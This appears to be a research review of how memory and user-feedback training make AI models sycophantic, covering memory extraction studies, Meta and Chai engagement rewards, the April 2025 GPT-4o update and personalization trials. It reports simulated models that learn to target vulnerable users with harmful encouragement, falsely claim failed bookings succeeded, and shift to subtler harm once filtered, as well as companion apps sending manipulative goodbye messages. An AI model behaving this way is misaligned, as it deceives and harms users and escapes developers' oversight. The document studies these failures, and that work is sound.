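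*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a 36-week trial that will explicitly aim to change what people want. About half of its 150 heart patients in rehabilitation will get prompts from a learning algorithm. The algorithm's reward comes from a weekly survey of how being active feels, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to continue. This objective deliberately creates the kind of influence incentive described earlier. Most patients would probably welcome the change, as Diana welcomed her trainer's nudges once she had some energy.

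The algorithm has to work out which of the twelve decisions it makes each week improved the survey score. It must also allow for burden, since badly timed prompts can make the app seem less useful and, only later, make exercise feel less pleasant. In simulations based on 28 people from an earlier study, a version that gave almost no weight to results more than two weeks away did worse than one that looked further ahead. The only version that beat sending prompts at random looked further ahead and also divided the weekly score among individual decisions, using early signs such as steps in the next four hours. Its advantage was small unless prompts had large effects.

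If ADAPT succeeds, patients should keep exercising when the prompts stop. The results in the table can't show whether that happens, because they all come from periods when participants were still receiving messages. Researchers plan to check this in another trial, described in DecenTrialz's *Testing Responses of Young Adults to Intervention Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*. Healthy people aged 18 to 29 will receive messages for a year, and the researchers will measure outcomes again six months after the last one.

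## How stored memories change an assistant's answers

HeartSteps keeps its estimate of a user as a set of numbers. An AI assistant can keep its estimate as notes in ordinary sentences, such as "User is trying to eat less fast food", and read them again months later. These notes form a memory profile. They change what the model reads before it answers, but not its weights. If Alice asks for dinner ideas, the model sees her question along with a few lines about her.

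### From a conversation to the next answer

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory systems extract, store and retrieve information. In an example adapted from the paper, Alice tells her assistant that a healthy knee bends to 115 degrees at most, and the assistant replies that 135 is normal.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and picks out short statements that seem worth keeping, such as "User thinks 115° is the maximum range for knee flexion."
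2. **Storage.** The system saves the statement alongside older notes. Of three widely used systems, Mem0 stores plain text and MemOS adds details such as the period a note applies to. Zep also keeps the original messages, linked to the people and facts they mention.
3. **Retrieval.** When Alice asks a question in a new chat, the system looks for notes related to it. Some setups return every note.
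4. **Formatting.** The system puts the retrieved notes into the model's prompt, often as a bulleted list above the question.

The model then answers without access to the original conversation. If the extraction step left out the assistant's correction, the model receives only Alice's mistake.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, stored a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a newer design, in which a background process reviews many past chats and keeps updating a broader picture of the user. For example, it can change a note about an upcoming trip to one about a past trip. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary is incomplete. Some users can still switch back to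 the old list.

### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's old list of saved memories, using chat histories that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 entries about 65 of them. It initiated 96 percent of those entries, and only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember something.

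The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates. Under the newer design, ChatGPT normally forms memories by taking notes automatically.

Most of the entries were faithful to the conversations. A language model acting as judge rated 77 percent as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported, and 4 percent as unsupported. In one case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana."

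A note that accurately records what a user said can still be a poor guide to what they want. About half of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, usually a desire. These are mostly stated preferences, which can go out of date. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely at times, which could stop being true within a couple of months. An assistant that keeps using such a note risks lock-in. OpenAI cites stale memories as one reason for the new design.

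### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being too agreeable or flattering, such as assuring a user that she did nothing wrong when she did. Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely, such as explaining health policy in a way that fits her politics, and it can happen even if the assistant never tells her she is right.

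For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' chatbot for everyday questions, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

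The models answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had generated from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
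| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini found no fault in about three out of ten cases without a memory profile, and in about three out of four with one. But unlike the full conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

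Some of the increase clearly did not come from information about the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated, computer-generated ones of the same length, agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The figure for Llama is less certain because over half of these conversations made the model produce gibberish, so the researchers had to discard them.

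Retrieving fewer memories may not help much. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a user profile and retrieved memories raised sycophancy by an average of 71.6 percent across three models, but changing the number of retrieved memories made almost no difference.

To measure mirroring, the students read short explanations of policies on ten political topics and rated how closely each matched their views. Giving a model a student's conversations significantly raised these ratings only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. A very accurate picture, compared with none, raised them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This test covered two models and did not include memory profiles. Students whose politics are easy to infer may also differ from the others in ways that affect their ratings.

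The effects of personalization also depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users. A judge model then compared each personalized answer with an unpersonalized one, so 50 percent means no difference. Personalization made the models' personal advice warmer but also more challenging. The personalized answer was the more emotionally validating one in 66 percent of comparisons, but the more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent.

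In debates, where the assistant acted more like a peer, personalization made it more open to the user's position. When the user disagreed with the assistant, the personalized answer was more open in 73 percent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details help a model play whatever role the conversation implies, making an adviser more probing and a peer more accommodating.

Another of their tests, which is closer to drift, used 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but enjoying extreme workouts. Over ten rounds of pressure from a simulated user, the assistant increasingly sided with the immediate preference. Arguments based on the user's supposed personal experience significantly increased this tendency, but a description of the user did not. The ten-round tests used only one model.

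Kelley and Riedl used conflicts from the same Reddit forum and found no consistent change in how models assigned blame. This seems to conflict with the large increases Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles. One possible reason is that Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the descriptions, which again suggests that the instruction to personalize mattered. But the two studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them can't show whether the instruction caused the difference. A better test would be to give the same model the same profile with and without the instruction.

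### How the correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues tested whether stored memories mislead a model more than the conversations they came from. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality, they had language models write conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. Five models then answered the questions with either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

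Sycophancy was higher with notes than with the full conversation in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, memory system and question set. The largest relative increase was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral questions, where the rate with Mem0 was 25 times the rate with the full conversation (40.2 percent against 1.6 percent). That ratio is large partly because the starting rate was low. On the science and medical questions, the same model's rate rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent.

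Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that extraction keeps the user's mistake and drops the assistant's correction. If so, sycophancy with Mem0 should be about the same whether the assistant originally agreed with the user or objected. On moral questions, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate with Mem0 was 43.7 percent when the assistant had agreed and 42.1 percent when it had objected. With Zep, which keeps the original messages, the corresponding rates were 24.8 and 15.7 percent. When users admitted the mistake themselves, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9 percent, so Mem0 can record a correction if the user makes it.

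The way a system presents its notes also matters. In a separate test, the researchers put either the notes or the full conversation into the prompt normally used for memories. The rate of sycophancy on moral questions was 31.2 percent with the notes and 21.4 percent with the conversation. With the same conversation in a minimal prompt, the rate was 12.6 percent. Text labeled as memory may therefore influence a model more than the same text without that label.

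They tried two ways of keeping the correction. The first relabeled the assistant's messages as the user's before sending them to Mem0, so that Mem0 would save their content too. This is easy to add to an existing system, but it could make the assistant's views look like the user's. The second replaced extraction with a written summary that preserves who said what. They also tried adding a warning that memories might contain misconceptions. The table gives results for GPT-5.2.

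| Method | Sycophancy on moral questions | Sycophancy on science and medical questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 7.8% | 73.6% |
| Warning about memories | 26.5% | 5.8% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| Written summary | 12.8% | 4.7% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not make the assistant worse at recalling facts. On moral questions, though, the rate with summaries was still about twice the 6.1 percent that GPT-5.2 showed with the full conversation. The summaries also had no way to reconcile new information with old, which an assistant would need to do after months of use.

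When the simulated users held correct beliefs, the stored notes often led models to correct their own wrong answers. A system that ignored everything users believe would lose these corrections. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a memory and when to limit, update or ignore it.

### When an agent decides what to save

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that choose what to write in their own notes. They tested sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one task, the user tells the agent that decluttering erases personal history and that people should catalog and keep everything. In a later chat, the user asks for a guide to help clients with cluttered rooms. One agent had saved the keep-everything method as the user's preference, so it told the clients to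 catalog every item.

The new chat contains nothing from the old one, so the claim can carry over only through saved notes. A judge model scored the agent's answers on four measures, including whether the agent sided with the user's claim and whether it treated the claim as fact. Averaged over these measures, the failure rate was 68.1 percent when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6 percent when it had not. Because the agent also failed without a saved note, memory can account for only the 32.5-point difference.

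The agents chose which claims to save, so they may have saved the ones they would have accepted anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task and 25.3 between runs with the same model and agent program. This makes it more likely that the notes themselves contributed.

The agents also altered claims as they saved them. In 38.8 percent of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a stable preference or a background fact. In 25 percent, they left out that the claim came from the user. *PersistBench* (2026), which supplied half of the underlying claims, identifies three kinds of memory that encourage sycophancy: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise.

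Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. Two took effect before the agent could save the claim. In another, the user asked the agent over two turns to correct or delete its note.

| Remedy | Failure rate in Hermes-Agent | Failure rate in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 36.5% |
| Weak warning before saving | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| Strong instruction not to save the claim | 29.3% | 29.9% |
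| Two turns of editing the note | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| For comparison: no remedy, only runs with no saved claim | 30.0% | 32.6% |

The strong instruction worked about as well as editing the note afterwards, and the user didn't have to find the mistake. It probably did more than reduce the number of saved claims. In Hermes-Agent, it lowered the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 percent. Based on the rates in the table, runs with a saved claim failed about 53 percent of the time without a remedy, compared with 30 percent for other runs. Saving fewer claims would therefore explain only about two points of the six-point improvement. The remaining notes overstated the claim less often, and the instruction may also have made the agent more skeptical.

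Taking the claim back in conversation helped less than editing the note. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced failures most, but the researchers didn't measure how much useful personalization would be lost if the agent also doubted accurate notes, such as one about Alice's nut allergy.

### Newer models and missing measurements

Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the older percentages are a poor guide to current products. Mao and colleagues compared several older models with their successors. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 percent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 percent with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI has also since replaced. But saving a claim still raised the failure rate across the four newest models in the comparison, from 16.8 percent without a saved claim to 40.8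 percent with one.

Companies' own memory tests may not reveal this risk. OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps its memories current. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the new memory system raised the score for following preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. Following preferences helps a vegetarian who wants recipes, but none of the three measures checks whether the assistant has become too agreeable. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly does so.

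The experiments above mostly measure answers, often with a language model as the judge. Jain and colleagues asked students to rate answers, but nobody checked whether those answers later changed what the students believed or wanted.

### How an agreeable chatbot could mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way such answers could change beliefs. In the model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and they are. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

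In each round, the user voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice the one she currently thinks more probable. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make up evidence.

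At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ in favor of the belief it supports. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99 percent sure of the false belief after hearing twelve more misleading reports than correct ones, because 99 percent certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and $1.5^{12}$ is the first power of 1.5 above 99.

It might seem that a chatbot restricted to true reports couldn't mislead her, but it can still choose which truths to report. If she voices the false belief, it gives a correct report only when both pieces of evidence point to the truth, which has a probability of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. If she voices the true belief, it needs only one such piece, which has a probability of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. If $b$ is her current confidence in the truth, the chance that the next report is correct is

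$$0.84\,b + 0.36\,(1-b) = 0.36 + 0.48\,b.$$

When the user in the model starts at even odds, the next report has a 60 percent chance of pointing her toward the truth, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once her confidence in the truth falls below about 29 percent, the next report is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. Three misleading reports in a row at the start are enough to push her below that level. The spiral happens because her opinion influences the evidence she gets next, even though nobody in the model is trying to convince her of anything false.

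Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered the simulated user and could invent evidence, the user became at least 99 percent sure of a false belief in half of the conversations. This happened less often when the chatbot could report only true information or when the user was warned that it might be sycophantic, but neither measure eliminated the effect. Warned users were misled more by a truthful chatbot than by one that could invent evidence, probably because the truthful chatbot's bias was harder to detect.

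The first user is "perfectly rational" only in the sense of reasoning correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The warned user does much better, and probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. If she starts at even odds and her uncertainty about the chatbot's sycophancy matches how sycophantic chatbots really are, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 percent of cases. That risk is small for one person but could still affect many people if a very large number used such a chatbot.

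The chatbot in this model stores no memories and responds only to the user's latest opinion. Suppose it had saved a note that the user doubts vaccines, and kept choosing true reports to support that doubt even when she voiced the opposite view. Every report would then have a 64 percent chance of being misleading. A user who trusted the chatbot would hear, on average, 0.28 more misleading reports than correct ones per round, and would be 99 percent sure of the false belief after roughly 43 rounds. The model leaves out other sources that real users can consult, such as doctors and newspapers.

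## What happens when user feedback retrains the model

A user can delete a note from a memory profile, but when developers use feedback to change a model's weights, there is no note to delete. The two main ways to do this are to pool many people's ratings to train one shared model, or to give each user a few parameters of their own. If Alice has her own parameters, a thumbs-up for an answer that excuses her eating burgers makes such answers noticeably more likely for her.

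### Training one model on everyone's reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta pooled users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users could leave a heart on any reply, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts. They then trained a chatbot on three combined rewards, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

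In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the weight at 0.1 and by 28 percent with the weight at 0.3. Safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased. The chatbot's tone became more "bubbly". Under heavy optimization, it also began ending chats with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a chat. The heart predictor sometimes gave refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate.

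A later Meta project ran into a similar problem with thumbs-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team set out to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch did so. But users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups gave flattery high scores. It also scored long answers above clarifying questions, which users rarely rated. The team therefore used the predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

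Training optimized one version too heavily for a reward model's scores. The reward model trained on user traffic scored this version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, yet engagement among active users was 2.9 percent lower in the live test. Nie and colleagues now try to keep that win rate below 65 percent. The limit guards against mistaken predictions of engagement, but it doesn't address the gap between engagement and what users would endorse.

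### A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained on the behavior of Chai users. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward. Feedback therefore changed the reward model's weights but not the chatbot's.

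The researchers compared three reward models with a version that had none, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

When replies were selected to keep people talking, conversations lengthened the most but retention improved the least. This fits the earlier point that long sessions and return visits can measure different things. Retention is probably the better sign that people valued the chatbot, but it would also rise if they had formed a habit they regretted, and users weren't asked whether they had.

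Rewarding a model for keeping a conversation going is especially doubtful when a user says goodbye, because a reply that lets the user leave earns nothing. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research which found that many companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. These sometimes increased users' activity after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Chai was among the companies studied, but the finding doesn't show that any company's reward model produced the messages. A developer could also have written them into a character's instructions.

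### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known feedback problem in a general assistant came from an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

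The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, and that the memory changes may also have contributed. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

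Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. Its A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that users reward. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

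It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post gives results for the same update without the new reward. The episode also involved one model shared by all users, so it isn't evidence about individual personalization.

### When training singles out a few users

A fault that appears in everyone's conversations is relatively easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that pooled ratings can also produce a model that behaves badly with only a few people. Their training loop worked like this:

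1. The current model talks with many simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the users, rates the conversations.
3. The researchers train the model toward its best-rated behavior and away from its worst-rated behavior.
4. The new version returns to step 1, and the loop continues until ratings stop rising.

The experiments covered four settings: a therapy-style chatbot whose users felt drawn to a harmful habit, an assistant whose booking tool failed without the user seeing it, advice about a risky choice, and questions about politics. The simulated users rewarded bad answers as real people might, for example by approving when the model supported a bad plan. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful choices, play down their risks and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also became more willing to agree with extreme political views.

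The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating almost everyone else properly.

Such a small group is enough if the model can identify its members. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply gains one point with them and loses one point with anyone else. Giving the reply to everyone changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to vulnerable users changes the average by +0.02. Training on these scores therefore discourages the reply if the model can't tell users apart, but rewards targeting vulnerable users if it can, however few they are. A memory profile could supply the details needed to tell them apart, so a model with one set of weights for everyone can still learn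 to treat people differently.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also tried using another language model to filter out harmful conversations, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of making bookings, which was harder to detect.

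The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful answers. It doesn't show how often real people reward them, because the users were simulated and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them do so. Williams and colleagues cite another study from the same period, with human participants, in which training on people's feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions.

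*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users of Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to favor conversations that had the potential to disempower them, roughly by weakening their judgment or control over their choices. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The result suggests that training on these ratings could reward disempowering behavior. It doesn't show that Anthropic trained a model this way or that the conversations harmed anyone.

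### Parameters for one person

In the simulation, the model had to infer what kind of user it was talking to. Williams and colleagues expected the problem to get worse if each user had their own parameters. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes a design between these two, training with a reward model that takes each user's long-term history into account.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested a model with individual parameters on the people whose ratings had trained it. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, an answer $y_1$ that the user preferred, another answer $y_2$, and the user's identifier $u$. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi$ the one in training. The first step is to calculate how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer:

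$$m(u) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

Each fraction compares the new model's probability of giving an answer with the original model's. If the preferred answer has become relatively more likely, $m(u)$ is positive. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the original, because a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the objective.

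Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\sigma(m(u)) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m(u_0))\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the examples, and $\sigma$ turns $m$ into the probability that the user prefers $y_1$. The term with $u$ uses Alice's parameters, and the term with $u_0$ uses those of a generic user. The generic term captures what people have in common, which lets the model serve someone who has never rated anything. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The pooled version uses the same kind of comparison but leaves out the user's identity.

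Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the answer Alice preferred and halved the probability of the other answer. Then $m = 0.5 \times \log 4 = \log 2$, and the predicted probability that she prefers the first answer rises from one half to two thirds.

Alice's parameters are a short list of weights. The system uses them to mix shared components into ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that it places before her prompt as if they were words. Training adjusts both her weights and the model's main weights. The objective depends only on which answer she preferred. If she preferred the reassuring answer because she was tired, training makes reassurance more likely. The same formula could use judgments she made weeks later, but that would require collecting different data.

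### Updating one person's parameters again and again

The PRISM-X model learned each person's preferences once. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, describe a system that keeps updating. It leaves the main model unchanged and gives each user an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When new writing from the user arrives, the system scores each piece:

$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

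Here $p_{\text{user}}$ is the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to the user's text with the user's current adapter, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the same average without the adapter. The score is high when the text is plausible in general but unusual for this user.

Suppose Alice has praised salads in her restaurant reviews for months.

| New text from Alice | $p_{\text{base}}$ | $p_{\text{user}}$ | Score |
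|---|---|---|---|
| Another review praising a salad | 0.2 | 0.4 | −2.3 |
| A review praising a burger | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Garbled text | 0.01 | 0.005 | −3.9 |

The burger review scores highest. The system trains the adapter only on the top 30 percent of new items, then stores up to 50 that the updated adapter still predicts poorly. When it writes for Alice, it can look up relevant stored items and combine them with what the adapter has learned.

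Kim and Kim tested this on product reviews and research abstracts, with 100 real writers for each. They divided each writer's history into five periods and measured how closely the system's text matched what the person wrote next. On a word-overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.326 for reviews, and a model without personalization scored 0.302. For abstracts, the scores were 0.350 and 0.301. The method of choosing training items mattered less for reviews. When the adapter was tested alone, training it on the top 30 percent of items scored 0.313, and training it on a random 30 percent scored 0.312.

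The paper uses "drift" to mean changes in the user, which are closer to preference shifts. Tracking these changes accurately doesn't show that they were good. Alice might praise burgers because her doctor has relaxed her diet or because an assistant has soothed her into giving it up. If her review were equally surprising in both cases, it would get the same score, and a system that predicted her next burger review would do well either way. Kim and Kim acknowledge that a passing topic can look like a lasting change and that repeatedly adapting to someone's current viewpoint may create an echo chamber.

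### What people preferred in a blind comparison

The PRISM-X experiment tested personalization by asking people to compare models, rather than by measuring text overlap. In 2023, participants in an earlier study had rated answers from language models and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was the base model, a small version of Meta's Llama. The second was trained on the pooled ratings from the earlier study, and the third had the personalized training described above. The fourth had no additional training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. Each person talked with all four models in four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing.

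| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with the base model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.78 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's ratings as well as the user's own. Individual data added only about 1.5 points, and the two trained models did not differ by a statistically significant amount in the final rankings. The original study had collected an average of about 46 ratings per person, so there was little individual data to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people who ask about the same topics as before may get some of the benefit from pooled training. The poor result for descriptions may not apply to the strongest models, which probably use them better.

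The two trained models also wrote longer answers than the other two, and a language model acting as judge rated their answers as more specific. On a 10-point scale, it also rated them 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. These figures combine the two trained models, so they don't show whether the individual parameters made either trait worse.

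People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the half-point increase would account for about 1.1 points of the trained models' average 6.9-point advantage over the other two. Specificity would account for about twice as much. These estimates are rough because the researchers didn't vary the traits independently. But they suggest that training mostly gave people more of something useful, along with some sycophancy that they also liked.

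The experiment covered one round of training, and its conversations lasted minutes, so it can't show whether another round would increase sycophancy again. It also couldn't test lock-in well, because 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still described their preferences.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order overall, but when it held its own conversations, it identified a participant's favorite only 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A more sycophantic message from a real person tended to precede a more sycophantic reply, while one from a simulated user tended to precede a less sycophantic reply. Developers who test feedback training on simulated users could therefore miss a form of escalation that occurs with real ones.

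Participants also rated the acceptability of different ways to personalize an assistant. Methods that ask for their preferences or ratings averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or psychological traits. They found the use of chat history helpful but were less comfortable with its effect on their autonomy. Asking people doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy, though, because the training that increased it used ratings they gave deliberately.

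## What trials find in people who use personalized assistants

PRISM-X measured which answers people like. To learn how an assistant affects its users, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants and measure the effects later. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 did this, varying memory, warmth, voice or agreeableness. Commercial products combine these features, so a user who grows attached to an assistant could be responding to any of them, or just to talking with it every day.

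### Five days of relationship advice

The most direct test of personalization is a trial by Google DeepMind researchers, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants first completed a long survey about their personality, life events and hobbies. Then, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, all 992 of them talked to an assistant about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair a strained relationship. The control group's assistant kept no information between sessions. The memory group's assistant received a summary of all earlier sessions, and the survey group's assistant received a profile based on the survey.

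The researchers preregistered their main outcomes (named them before collecting data) and corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct the exploratory results, so some of these are more likely to be due to chance. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Type of result | Change per session in the control group | Difference with personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
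| Closeness to the assistant | Preregistered | +0.19 | None detected |
| Self-rated depth of what people shared | Preregistered | +0.12 | None detected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | Preregistered | Measured once | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | Exploratory | +0.12 | None detected |
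| Personal details counted in messages | Exploratory | +0.13 | Memory: a further +0.08 per session |
| Willingness to take the advice | Exploratory | +0.08 | After session 1: −0.35 with memory, −0.41 with survey |

People felt closer to the assistant each day whether or not it had any information about them. In the control group, closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session. The estimate for the memory group was 0.03 points higher, with a standard error of 0.03, so memory could have made the rise slightly slower or more than 50% faster. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD, so it is good evidence against a large effect of personalization over five days, but it could have missed a small one. Even on the last day, the memory assistant had only four earlier conversations to draw on.

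The count of personal details rose about 60 percent faster with memory than without. This could feed a personalization loop, because each new detail gives the assistant more to store, and a fuller memory may draw out more details. The evidence is tentative, because the difference in average count over the whole week, 3.34 in the memory group against 3.04 in the control group, narrowly missed significance after correction. People in the memory group didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate, so they may have shared more without noticing.

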